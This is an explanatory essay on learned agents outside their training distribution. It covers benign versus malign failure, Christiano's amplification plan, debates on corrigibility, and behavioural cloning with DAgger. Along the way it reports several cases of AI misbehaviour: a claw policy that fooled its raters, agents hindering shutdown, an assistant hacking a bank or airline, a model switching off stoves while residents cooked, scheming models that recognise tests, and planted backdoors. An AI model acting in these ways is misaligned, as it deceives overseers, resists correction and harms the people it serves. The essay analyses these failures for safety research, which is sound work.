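# Safe but Incompetent: How Learned Agents Behave Outside Their Training Distribution

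## What it means for an agent to be safe but incompetent

A learned agent is a program that chooses its actions by a rule fitted to examples in training, rather than by rules that somebody wrote down. Robots, driving software and chatbots can be learned agents. They tend to do well in situations that resemble their training and less predictably elsewhere. In an unfamiliar situation, an agent may lose its skill, or it may keep its skill and use it for something its makers never wanted. An agent is safe but incompetent if it loses its skill but does not work against the people it serves. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (roughly, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want), proposed in 2017 that training should at least ensure that agents fail in no worse way than this.

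### How training produces a policy

An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

One way to train an agent is by demonstration. A person, the demonstrator, does the task many times while a computer records each situation and the action the person took. Training then adjusts the network until it gives a high probability to the recorded action in each recorded situation, which produces an imitator. Another common way is to use ratings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a method in which developers use the user's feedback to learn a reward function, which scores behaviour, and then train the policy to earn high scores. In both methods, the overseer is the person or team who supplies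 the behaviour or judgments used in training.

Ratings can mislead even in familiar situations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy that people rated on how well it grabbed a ball with a claw. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the raters.

Now take a robot that clears the kitchen table after dinner. Its makers train it in one home, partly on recordings of a person steering it and partly on the family's ratings. In that home the plates are white, the bin stands beside the sink, and anything left on the table is either a dish to wash or a scrap to throw away. The robot's training distribution is the range of situations that supply its examples, together with how often each one occurs. Write D(x) for the frequency of situation x and L(x) for the size of the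 robot's error there. Training tries to make the average error small:

average error = sum over all x of D(x) · L(x)

Each situation counts in proportion to how often it occurs. A spill that happens at one dinner in ten thousand has a weight of 1/10,000, so the robot can handle spills terribly and still have an excellent average. A situation that never came up has a weight of zero, so the formula doesn't limit what the robot does there.

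Then the makers move the robot to a second home, where the plates are blue, the bin is inside a cupboard, and the family leaves letters and a box of pills on the table. This difference between training and use is called a distribution shift, and a table with pills on it is "off distribution".

### How far more examples help

More varied training does help a household robot work in a new home. *π0.5* (2025) describes a robot model whose developers collected about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in about 100 homes and tested the model only in homes outside that set. To isolate the effect of variety, they trained versions on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, using the same number of distinct samples for each. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version with 104 locations did about as well as a control version trained on data from the test homes.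 The main score was roughly the share of a task's steps that the robot completed, so the results are evidence about skill and provide little evidence about whether a robot would handle someone's pills safely.

Other robot models generalize less well to new settings. *HEIR* (2026) tested openly available models in natural household scenes without further training, and they often failed so severely that scoring them was pointless.

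*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (Plaut) argues that no amount of training data can prepare an agent for every situation. The world keeps changing, so an agent can meet a situation that did not exist when its training ended. Training data can also be ambiguous. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on a counter holding only mugs and ingredients, and then finds a vase there. Breaking the vase might be good, bad or neutral, and the training data are consistent with all three. Developers can add vases to the data, but they cannot add everything. The table-clearing robot has the same problem, because nothing it saw in the first home indicates whether pills count as scraps.

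The problem also occurs in medicine and driving. Plaut cites a 2018 finding that neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Plaut also cites US accident investigators, who traced a self-driving car's collision with a pedestrian partly to the car's inability to identify someone crossing outside a crosswalk.

### Skill and intention

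An agent is competent if it can achieve what it is trying to do in its current situation. It is benign if it does not use its skill to pursue ends the overseer would oppose.

Benignness is close to what Christiano means by alignment. He calls an AI system aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns the system's motive, not its knowledge or ability. In his example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes the operator likes them, but the operator really prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because it was trying to get what the operator wanted. Benignness is a lower standard, since a robot that freezes in the doorway is benign even though it is not trying to help anybody.

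Christiano concedes that the definition is imprecise. Nobody has settled what "trying" means for a neural network, and it seems to be a mistake to infer an agent's aims from its training objective. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but most people do not try to have as many descendants as possible.

A benign failure is a harmful mistake that comes from lack of skill, while a malign failure is harm that comes from skill applied to a bad goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, and both kinds of failure fit that definition. The table-clearing robot could acquire a bad goal without anyone intending it. In the first home, the table was always bare once its dishes were washed, so the family's ratings rewarded washing the dishes and baring the table equally,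 and training may have instilled the wrong goal.

The move to the second home can then turn out in four ways:

| | Skill survives the move | Skill does not survive |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign** | Washes the blue plates and leaves the pills and letters alone | Cannot find the bin, drops a glass, stops in the middle of the room |
| **Not benign** | Strips the table and throws the pills and letters out with the scraps | Reaches for the pills to throw them out, but cannot grip the box |

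Safe but incompetent is the upper right cell. Researchers call one common route to the lower left cell goal misgeneralization.

Vladimir Mikulik set out this two-dimensional picture in *2-D Robustness*, an August 2019 forum post that came out of work with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger. He proposed splitting robustness, the degree to which a system keeps working away from its training, into two axes, "something like" capabilities and alignment, and matched the two ways of failing to Christiano's benign and malign failures. Researchers had usually treated robustness as a single quantity, which implies that more is always better. With two axes, robust skill is good only to the extent that the system's aim is equally robust. For some systems, Mikulik would prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

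### Why competent and malign is the combination people fear

A robot that cannot grip the pill box leaves the pills where they are. A skilled robot with the same aim gets past obstacles, which can include a person reaching for the off switch. *2-D Robustness* singles out the danger that a sufficiently capable agent might hinder human attempts to shut it down. Christiano distinguishes malign failures, which consistently push the world away from what people value, from benign failures, which do not. Benign failures resemble holes in a computer's security and can still do great damage, especially if an attacker finds them.

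Making a poor machine more capable, the usual remedy, may also backfire. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that scores the predicted results. A better predictor makes the agent less clumsy, but if the scoring part has a systematic bias, it also makes the agent more effective at reaching the wrong results. One commenter on Mikulik's post forecasts the same pattern more generally, with failures of skill fading as systems grow and failures of alignment getting worse. The overall fear is about how bad malign failures could become in very capable systems, whereas the pneumonia detectors and the self-driving car failed because they lacked skill.

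### Where the distinction strains

A benign agent can still cause harm. A pilot who sincerely wants to land the plane but does not know how will probably crash it. The table-clearing robot can move the pills out of the way of the plates and leave them within a toddler's reach. Doing nothing is not always safe either, for a robot or a pilot. Plaut agrees that an agent that aims at safety and falls short differs in an important way from one that never had the aim, but holds that people ultimately care about how the agent behaves.

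The line between benign and malign also blurs when an agent optimizes hard for a slightly wrong guess at what people want. Suppose the robot estimates how much the family will like each possible plan, and each estimate equals the true value plus some error. A small error rarely matters much if the robot compares only a handful of ordinary plans, but if it searches through millions, it will tend to choose one whose value it greatly overestimates. For example, a robot that takes "tidy" to mean "few objects in view" may stack the plates neatly when it has few options, but with a wide enough search it will find that throwing out everything in the flat scores higher. The robot is then using all its skill against the family's interests because of a mistake about a fact, like the one about the apples.

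Christiano raised this difficulty himself. He hoped to keep the distinction sharper by training agents to be corrigible rather than to find the best possible outcome, though in 2018 he called that hope highly speculative. A corrigible agent is disposed to keep its overseer informed, in control and able to correct it.

An agent can also do exactly what its user asked and still count as malign. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier on Security, 2026) gives the example of an AI that books a flight by hacking the airline, and distinguishes this from plain failure, such as fetching the second quarter's figures when the user wanted the third's. The AI that hacks the airline is competent, but it is malign under the definition used here because most users would oppose the hacking.

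It can be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulation of household robots, tested the language model Gemma in one house and then in ten other homes. Gemma passed 42.0% of the 174 pairings of home and task that a scripted robot could complete, compared with the 60.3% implied by its results on the same tasks in the first house. Gemma had not been trained in the first house either, so the drop shows how poorly results in one house predict results in others. Gemma also made prohibited interventions in 15 episodes, compared with none in the main run. In seven of the eight homes where researchers ran one cooking task, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. It may have mistaken a stove in use for a forgotten one, which would make the failure benign, but a model with a fixed aim of keeping stoves off would produce the same count.

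Commenters on *2-D Robustness* argued that any clumsy policy can be described as perfectly pursuing some odd goal. For example, a planner that keeps choosing bad routes is ideal for someone who likes those routes. Separating a policy's skill from its aim therefore requires assumptions beyond its behaviour. The reply in the same thread was that observers usually have more evidence than behaviour alone, because they can retrain the system a little or reword its instructions and see whether the fault disappears. That seems right for many everyday cases, but it does not provide a measure of skill or aim, and Mikulik acknowledges in the post that the two axes have no obvious grounding in measurable quantities.

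### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

An average-case guarantee limits the agent's expected error over a given distribution, while a worst-case guarantee limits how badly it can behave on any input.

If the makers have shown that the robot does at most one cent of damage per dinner on average, an event that occurs at one dinner in ten million can still do up to $100,000 of damage, because 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,000. In general, if the average loss is at most ε, an event of probability p can carry a loss of up to ε/p, which grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. The guarantee holds only for the distribution behind the average, so it gives the second family no assurance.

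Testing does not guarantee safety either. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, and notes that billions of samples may not contain a single instance if the behaviour is rare enough. If the robot does something catastrophic in one decision out of a billion, there is about a 37% chance that a billion independent trials would show no catastrophe. Yet a million such robots, each making a thousand decisions a day, would average one catastrophe daily.

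Nobody can expect a worst-case guarantee of competence, because any robot will fail in some kitchen. Christiano thinks it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate every benign failure, so he wants the guarantee to cover only malign ones. That is easier to meet, since the robot need not know the right action in every kitchen as long as it never uses its skill against the family. A robot with no battery would meet it, so the guarantee is useful only for an agent that also performs well on average. Even this narrower guarantee may be impossible to achieve, because it has to hold for every input a neural network could receive, including those no tester thought to try. A developer might also build an agent that satisfies it and have no way of knowing.

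## Christiano's plan for training a benign agent from a benign overseer

Christiano's plan, published in March 2017, concerns model-free reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts toward those that earn more. A "model-free" agent learns directly which action to take, without first learning how the world works and then planning. Christiano wanted a version of this training that produces agents that are both benign and competitive, meaning about as good at their tasks as any that developers could build without regard for safety. If the benign agents were less capable, commercial pressure would favour the unsafe ones.

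The plan starts with a benign overseer, such as a careful person, and is meant to pass the overseer's good intentions on to a series of faster and more capable machines.

### From overseer to agent and back

For the table-clearing robot, the overseer, H, might be a family friend who can work out how any table should be cleared but needs an hour to do so.

H cannot score all of the millions of attempts that the robot makes in training, so the developers learn a reward function from H's scores on a sample of them and use it to train the robot. The resulting agent, A, is much faster than H and somewhat less capable.

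Christiano claimed that if H is benign and the training process is robust, then A will "remain benign off of the training distribution", though it may be incompetent there. In a second home with pills on the table, A might then fail to find the bin, but it wouldn't use its skill to get rid of the pills. Christiano did not have a training process that was robust in this sense, and he considered this the plan's largest technical uncertainty. One candidate was adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs on which the agent misbehaves and train it on them.

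Repeating this step alone would produce weaker and weaker agents, because each agent is less capable than its overseer. The plan therefore has a second step, which Christiano calls amplification. H gets an hour to think about a question and can consult A thousands of times. If the family wants a plan for a month of housework, H might ask one copy of A to list who takes which medicine and another to work out which days the bins go out, then combine the answers. Christiano writes Hᴬ for H working with this help. Hᴬ is slow and costs thousands of times as much to run as A, but it may make better decisions than either H or A could make alone.

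Hᴬ then serves as the overseer for the next round. Its scores train a new agent, A⁺, which runs as fast as A but is more capable. H consults copies of A⁺, that combination trains a further agent, and so on:

H → A → Hᴬ → A⁺ → Hᴬ⁺ → …

Developers could also replace the series of agents with a single agent that trains continuously while helping to set its own reward. Christiano thought this version was more practical, but it adds a danger. If H relies on A's advice when scoring A, training can settle into a state where A manipulates its scores and is rewarded for doing so. H could guard against this by sometimes ignoring A or by consulting an older copy of it.

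Christiano and Amodei called OpenAI's early experiments with amplification preliminary and expected later versions to include feedback from actual people.

### What the agent can do and what it costs

A can do roughly those tasks that H can do and the training algorithm can learn. If H can't tell a good way of storing insulin from a bad one, H's scores won't favour the good one, so A can't learn it from them. If H knows exactly how to fold a fitted sheet but the algorithm can't learn the movements, A won't learn to fold one even if H's scores are correct.

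Christiano doesn't treat capability as a single scale. If one agent is better at folding and another at medicine, neither is more capable overall. His argument that the series will eventually match the best agents the algorithm can produce therefore assumes that amplification can push past any level short of the maximum, and that a more capable agent never yields a less capable Hᴬ. Under these assumptions, the series can't stall below the maximum, because amplification would lift the overseer above the level where it stalled, and training on that overseer's scores would then lift the next agent above it too. Christiano called the notion of capability behind this argument a "leaky abstraction".

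Safety must also be cheap enough that developers will pay for it. Christiano divides most of the extra cost into two parts. One is the additional training needed to learn the reward and to make the agent robust. The other is the overseer's time, which equals the number of calls to the overseer for each call to the agent, multiplied by how much more a call to the overseer costs. He would be happy with these values:

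10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 20%

Here the additional training adds 10%. The developers consult the overseer once for every 10,000 runs of the agent, and each consultation costs as much as 1,000 runs, which adds another 10%. Training a series of agents adds further cost, though not necessarily much. If each agent takes 20% as long to train as its successor, the earlier agents together add about 25% to the cost of training the last one.

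Christiano hoped for these figures but had not measured them. The first 10% is the most doubtful because it includes the overhead of robustness, which nobody knew how to achieve, however large the overhead.

### Why every round needs robustness

Christiano argues by induction that all these agents are benign. H is benign at the start. If an overseer is benign, the agent trained on its scores is benign, and if an agent is benign, H working with copies of it is benign. Every agent in the series is therefore benign, however long the series runs. Christiano offered this as plausible reasoning and did not know whether anyone could make it fully precise.

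Both links can fail. For the training link, suppose A behaved well in every situation it met in training, but has a bad goal that shows only when a question mentions medicine. In the next round, H consults A thousands of times on questions from harder tasks, and some of them mention medicine. A's answers shape the scores that train A⁺, so A⁺ can learn the bad goal in ordinary training and show it without any unfamiliar input. Each round of the plan creates its own distribution shift because it changes the questions that the agents receive. H therefore needs more than good intentions, and must also be able, with A's help, to recognize a malign action when scoring it.

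The amplification step can fail even if every part is benign. Christiano said in a later discussion that a giant organization made of aligned agents can still be unaligned. Suppose H asks one copy of A what the family values, and asks another which course of action would best serve those values. Both questions sound harmless, but the first copy's answer is only a rough guess, and the second copy searches for whatever scores highest on that guess, which may include stopping the family from interfering. Christiano's remedy was for H to ask what to do given a best guess about the family's values, and for each copy to notice and reject any step whose purpose is to stop people from correcting it. He wasn't sure this could work throughout a long calculation.

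Christiano also warned that an agent may be benign only with high probability, and that the chance of error may grow exponentially from round to round. If the first agent had a 0.01% chance of failing and that chance doubled each round, it would be 10.24% after ten rounds (0.01% × 2¹⁰).

Doubling could even be too optimistic. If each of A's answers has an independent 0.01% chance of being malign, and one malign answer is enough to spoil H's decision, then the chance of a spoiled decision after H consults A a thousand times in a single round is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

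Christiano responded by requiring that amplification make the combined system more reliable as well as more capable. For instance, H could put each question to three copies of A and take the majority answer. If each copy fails independently with a small probability p, the majority fails with a probability of about 3p², so 0.01% falls to about 0.000003%. But voting helps only with random errors. Copies of the same network tend to make the same mistake on the same strange input, and if each copy is more likely than not to fail on a question, voting increases the chance of failure, for example from 60% per copy to 64.8% for the majority. Shared failures are most likely on unfamiliar inputs, so redundancy can't replace robust training.

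In 2017 Christiano thought the chance was "perhaps as high as 50%" that the basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art model-free agents. His estimate did not cover agents that plan extensively with a learned model of the world, which he expected to be an obstacle.

### Why malign failures may be easier to prevent

In February 2018 Christiano returned to robustness, the piece still missing from his plan. He thought that aligning systems built with existing methods might prove impossible, and that one of the most likely reasons was the difficulty of guaranteeing good behaviour in the worst case. He had hope because he was trying to prevent only malign failures, and because of an argument about how networks acquire intelligence.

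Most networks learn by gradient descent. The training program measures the network's error on some examples, works out how the error would change if each number in the network were slightly larger or smaller, and moves every number a little in the direction that reduces the error. For a single number w, the update is

change in w = −η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the error on the training examples and η is a small step size. If a part of the network has no effect on the output for any training example, changing its numbers doesn't change the error. The derivative ∂L/∂w is then zero, and gradient descent leaves that part as it was at the random start.

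A malign failure needs intelligence, because the agent has to pursue a bad end competently. Gradient descent builds intelligence only in parts of the network that do something during training. So the machinery behind a malign failure must also run during training, under conditions where it happens to produce good behaviour. To throw out the pills on purpose, the robot would have to recognize objects, plan a route around the chairs and close its gripper. It already uses all of these skills to clear plates, and would use them against the family only in circumstances that were new to it.

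Christiano thinks inspectors have a better chance of catching malign failures than benign ones, because a benign failure can come from any part of the network, including parts that never learned anything. To look for malign failures, inspectors don't have to imagine every situation the agent might face. They can study what the network computes on its training examples and look for machinery that would do harm under other conditions.

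Christiano illustrates this with a story he admits is exotic. Aliens simulate human evolution to produce a mathematician, then take some humans out of the simulation and train them on alien problems. The humans solve every problem, so tests of their behaviour suggest they always will. But they may be working only because they believe they'll die otherwise, and may plan to stop as soon as they can escape. Aliens who could read their thoughts would find this out during training.

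*Plan B*, a recent talk on training language models to fail less severely, makes a related point about scheming, in which a model hides its real goals by acting aligned. It would be hard for such a model to fully separate the thinking that serves its hidden goal from the thinking it uses to appear aligned, because many habits of thought learned in training are useful for any goal.

Christiano was also optimistic because some properties are easy for a network to satisfy. A network with random weights never carries out a clever plan to disable its overseer, and neither do many networks that are good at clearing tables. Training might therefore rule out such plans on every input without making the network much less skilled.

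The argument about machinery seems right, at least for networks whose skills all come from gradient descent on known examples. But it only shows that evidence of a future malign failure exists somewhere in the network during training. Someone still has to find and understand that evidence, and the machinery may look entirely ordinary because it does ordinary work in training. Christiano warned that the discussion was very subtle and easy to get wrong.

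### Whether an agent can be intelligent off distribution

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the argument in 2018, but he read it too strongly, as a claim that a network can't behave intelligently at all in unfamiliar situations. He had some sympathy for the idea that AI systems generalize poorly, but was not confident of it, especially for a system with general intelligence.

Christiano replied that he was not assuming this. He claimed that the intelligent parts of a network must do something during training, because only doing well in training makes them intelligent. This leaves open what those parts can do outside training. Shah accepted the clarification and traced the confusion to Christiano's remark that a model's behaviour can only be intelligent "when it is exercised on the training distribution". Shah had read this as saying that the model is intelligent only while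 it faces familiar inputs, whereas Christiano meant that a behaviour becomes intelligent only if the model has practised it during training.

The same confusion appears in a later forum post, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, which restates Christiano's argument as the "Aligned or Benign Conjecture". The conjecture is that if an agent's training rewards the right behaviour, but the agent enters a situation too unfamiliar for it to stay aligned, it will not act intelligently there either.

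If this were true, an agent's skill would always fail before, or together with, its good intentions, and developers would get safe incompetence without having to make training robust. The post also gives a reason to doubt this. A network may consist of parts that each do one job well, and a situation can be new to the agent as a whole without being new to any of the parts. The post's example is a soldier agent that, in a strange environment, might defect to another army and still fight well.

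One reply rejected the conjecture but defended the narrower argument. Machinery that works in deployment must also have worked in training, and in a sense it does the same thing in both, but that doesn't mean it still aims at the same goal, or at any goal connected with the training reward. A separate comment cited experiments on goal misgeneralization, in which agents in simple environments kept their skill but pursued the wrong goal. Those experiments refute the conjecture as a general rule, though an agent may still lose both its skill and its intended goal in many cases.

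The reply that rejected the conjecture also described a limit of the narrower argument. Someone who tampers with a network can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off. If the machinery behind it does nothing at all on the training distribution, then according to the reply there is very little hope of finding it by inspection before anyone has seen the trigger.

Another commenter proposed shutting the agent down whenever it receives unfamiliar inputs. A separate network would learn to compress the agent's training inputs and would trigger a stop if a new input compressed badly. For example, a factory robot that opened an emergency exit and saw open sky would come to a controlled halt. The objection was that the compressor also generalizes. Images of a new machine might compress well because it looks like the old ones, so the robot would keep running even though the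 new machine behaves differently and calls for different treatment.

### Wei Dai's objection: an overseer who sees only small questions

H can fail too, because a long and strange document might confuse, persuade or trick a person, and the next agent would then be trained on H's mistakes. To protect H, Christiano proposed breaking every task into pieces so small and common that H is unlikely to meet anything harmful. He acknowledged that this replaces the original person with an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries.

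Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that such an overseer may lose what the plan is meant to preserve. Dai compared the problem with translation. A skilled translator knows far more than any dictionary or grammar contains, but can use much of that knowledge only when reading a whole sentence in context. If H sees one word at a time, H can't use that knowledge, and the translation suffers.

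Dai thought that keeping someone in control might depend on the same kind of knowledge. To help the family properly, H has to understand what they are like, work out what they mean, and weigh their request against their other values and their wish to stay in charge. People do this without being able to explain how. An overseer who handles only fragments would tend to take requests too literally and would not notice when they were ambiguous.

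The amplified system could try to learn the missing understanding from outside, by reading or by asking other people. Dai saw the same dilemma there, because a system that asks people large, complicated questions may confuse or corrupt them and then learn from the result, but small questions won't get it the information it needs. He concluded that there was no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

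Christiano called Dai's objection reasonable but not decisive. He split the goal into three parts. The agents must reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour, such as deceiving the overseer or escaping correction. Researchers must work out whether avoiding it tends to lead to good outcomes. The agents must also be competent enough to benefit from that tendency. Dai's objection mostly concerns the last part. Christiano agreed that a restricted overseer would start out poor at modelling the user and spotting ambiguity. He hoped for a small core of reasoning that never works against the user and that gets better at these tasks as amplification makes it more capable.

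Dai later added a note to the post explaining that Christiano used "corrigible" in a slightly different sense than Dai had assumed. Dai had taken corrigibility to include understanding people about as well as a typical human does. Christiano meant only that the agent helps as well as it can, and he admitted that his earlier writing had been unclear.

The clarification removes part of the objection, but the practical problem remains. A commenter in the same discussion suggested that an overseer with plenty of information might make the system competent without keeping its intentions good, while a tightly restricted overseer might keep its intentions good without making it competent. Experiments are needed to find out whether some middle setting gives enough of both, and Dai also wanted to see them.

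### The assistant that hacks a bank

The discussion centered on an example from Dai, in which a user asks an AI to make some money. The AI doesn't know that hacking into a bank is against the user's morals, so it does this, without being caught. Dai asked what kind of failure this was.

Christiano counted this as a failure of competence, because the assistant was trying to help but was mistaken about what the user would accept. He expected a competent agent to avoid this particular mistake, and he thought the mistake far too mild to ruin the plan. The assistant would have been incorrigible if it had hidden the hack because it knew the user would otherwise object, or if it had weakened the usual ways of keeping people informed. Christiano thought those failures were much easier to rule out than ignorance, because they require the agent to do something actively wrong.

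Another commenter disagreed, arguing that the assistant's intentions were at fault because it had optimized its rough model of the user's morals too hard, without asking any questions. An agent that meant well, the commenter argued, would know its model was rough and would check before doing something drastic. The commenter's example of a real competence failure was an assistant that underestimates the police when its user approves of the hack as long as nobody goes to jail.

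The bank example fits poorly with the definition of "malign" that applied to the AI that hacked an airline to book a flight. Hacking a bank also takes skill, and most users would also oppose it. But Christiano classifies the bank hack by what the assistant knew and whether the user was left able to object. His guarantee could therefore permit some skilled and serious harm, as long as the agent did not conceal it or resist correction. The guarantee also depends on facts that are hard to observe, because a hack that stays secret by accident looks just like one the assistant hid on purpose.

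### The basin of attraction around corrigibility

Christiano can tolerate mistakes like the bank hack because he expects corrigible agents to help people fix them. In June 2017 he argued that corrigibility has a broad "basin of attraction", meaning that an agent that starts out close enough to corrigible will tend to become more so. An agent with a slightly wrong picture of its overseer's preferences can still work out that the overseer wants the picture to improve. If it designs a successor, it will try to give the successor a better picture. Christiano compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep leads back to the path, rather than along a balance beam.

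Christiano had in mind agents that care about what the overseer wants right now. Such an agent switches off when the overseer presses the off button, because the overseer wants it to. It can predict that people dislike being lied to without an accurate theory of human values. An agent that instead pursues its own estimate of humanity's long-term good might accept correction only while correction served that estimate, so a slight error in the estimate could make it an adversary.

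Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about corrigibility, worried that an AI could seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then behave in unforeseen ways when it became more intelligent and reconsidered the principle of corrigibility. Christiano answered that the principle would shape how the agent reasons, rather than being a rule for the agent to examine and reconsider. He also thought training an AI to be corrigible was more like breeding an animal to be docile than breeding it to care about one precise and complicated thing.

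*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a more recent essay, accepts that people can correct a nearly corrigible agent's visible faults, but argues that important faults will remain after the visible ones are fixed. The essay compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. They fix leaks and drag until the ship passes every test, but the ship must then survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. To prepare for that, the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake, which more testing on the lake can't supply.

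For an AI system, the lake is a laboratory where it has little control and has not yet thought much about itself. The ocean is the same laboratory after the system has helped run ten large research projects, improved its own design and reflected on why it does what it does. The essay describes several faults that every early test could fail to detect. For example, an agent might behave well by imagining what a wiser overseer would approve of, but consult this imaginary overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. As the agent learns more, it consults the overseer less and eventually loses this restraint on its behavior.

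An agent that wants to be corrected should in principle report such a fault, but according to the essay, the agent can only guess how it will change, much like its developers. Developers who notice bad behaviour usually add examples of it to the training data. The behaviour then goes away, but they can't tell whether they have removed its cause or only taught the agent to pass the test. In the essay's view, going through the change slowly and testing throughout doesn't solve this either, because an agent that comes to prefer not to be corrigible may by then be clever enough to recognize a test.

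The essay concludes that this route is nearly certain to fail, a stronger conclusion than its evidence supports. Its estimate comes from imagining hidden faults in several hypothetical designs and judging how likely each fault is. The essay concedes that this method can overstate the danger, because the estimate rises with the writer's creativity in thinking up faults, and that nobody knows how future systems will work internally.

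Its central point is harder to dismiss, and Christiano granted part of it in 2017. He wrote that if an agent has to learn corrigibility, its corrigibility is itself vulnerable to failures of robustness and does not adequately protect against them. The basin can correct an agent's errors about other things as long as the agent stays corrigible, but it does not establish that the agent will stay corrigible in a situation unlike any in training. The plan still depends for that on the robust training that Christiano left as an open problem.

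Evidence could settle some of this, but there is little so far. Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, and he also expects a basin of attraction around it. He told Robert Wiblin in a podcast interview that essentially nobody had followed up the proposal with benchmarks or training runs.

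## A cloned driver that drifts off the road

The table-clearing robot met unfamiliar inputs because its makers moved it to a second home, but an agent can also reach them through its own mistakes in the place where it learned its task. Suppose a driving policy copied from a person makes a small steering error and drifts half a metre off centre. The person never drove there, so the policy has no example to follow. Its next action is likely to be worse, which takes the car further out. Researchers call this compounding error, and it is probably the simplest way for an imitator to lose its skill even if its goal is good.

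Behavioural cloning means training an imitator purely on recorded demonstrations. The network never drives during training, so its own mistakes don't appear in the data.

### ALVINN and the missing examples of recovery

In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built a neural network that steered a modified van. *ALVINN* (1988) describes the first version, which learned from simulated images of roads. If the simulated roads were less curved than the real one, the network had trouble with sharp bends.

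*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how Pomerleau then trained the network on a person's driving instead. The network, tiny by current standards, took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, passed it through five hidden units, and produced a steering direction across 30 output units. While a person drove, the training program used each image as the input and the person's steering as the correct answer.

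Pomerleau saw that a good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so a network that learned only by watching one would never see how to get back there. He used software to create the missing examples. For each camera image, the software produced 14 more, seven shifted to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, and adjusted the steering to suit each one. After about five minutes of watching a person drive at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at up to 20, including on parts of the road it had not seen.

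This worked because simple geometry gives the right correction for a shifted view of a road. It is much harder to compute what a robot should do with a glass slipping out of its gripper.

### How a small error rate becomes a large cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the cost of compounding error can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a drive lasts T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). J(π) is the expected total cost when the imitator π drives, and J(π\*) is the expected total cost when the demonstrator drives. Let ε be the imitator's average chance per step of choosing a different action from the demonstrator, measured in the states the demonstrator visits.

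Until its first mistake, the imitator has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in familiar states. The chance that it makes a first mistake somewhere in the drive is therefore at most Tε. After that it may be somewhere no example covers, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which adds at most T. Multiplying the two gives

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

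For a drive of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the chance of any mistake is at most 0.1, and the extra cost is at most 0.1 × 100 = 10. Based on the error rate alone, we would expect only 0.1 mistakes over the drive.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example where this growth occurs. A program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before, but in use it has to rely on its own previous answer. With the same values of T and ε, the formula for this example gives about 4.7 expected mistakes.

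The bound improves if the imitator has a low error rate in the states that it reaches itself. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Now imagine handing over the drive gradually. The demonstrator first drives all of it, then the imitator drives only the first step, then the first two, and so on. Each extra step under the imitator adds at most u times its chance of a mistake at that step. Adding up all T steps gives

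J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε

If the demonstrator can quickly steer back to the middle of the road, u is about 1, and the extra cost in the example is at most 0.1. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as 100, and the bound is 10 again.

The comparison of 10 with 0.1 also slightly overstates the second method's advantage, because it assumes that the imitator can reach the same error rate over a wider and messier set of states, which may be harder to learn.

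### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to obtain a low error rate in the imitator's own states. It works as follows:

1. The demonstrator does the task, and the developers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy does the task itself, and the developers record every state it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. The demonstrator labels each of these states with the action they would have taken there.
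4. The developers add the labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, and finally keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the demonstrator can also take the controls some of the time, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with states that a better one would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct steering. The policy was a linear formula that turned the colours in a 25 by 19 pixel image into a joystick position five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples, to the training data.

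Plain cloning did not improve with more of the person's laps, because they were all much alike and contained almost no recoveries. A driver trained with an earlier method, which mixed policies from successive rounds, still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds. A driver trained with DAgger almost never fell after five rounds, and never after 15.

The same thing happened in a Super Mario game, where the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so its clone had no examples of getting unstuck and often stayed pressed against one. DAgger added these stuck positions to the training data, and later policies learned to get out of them.

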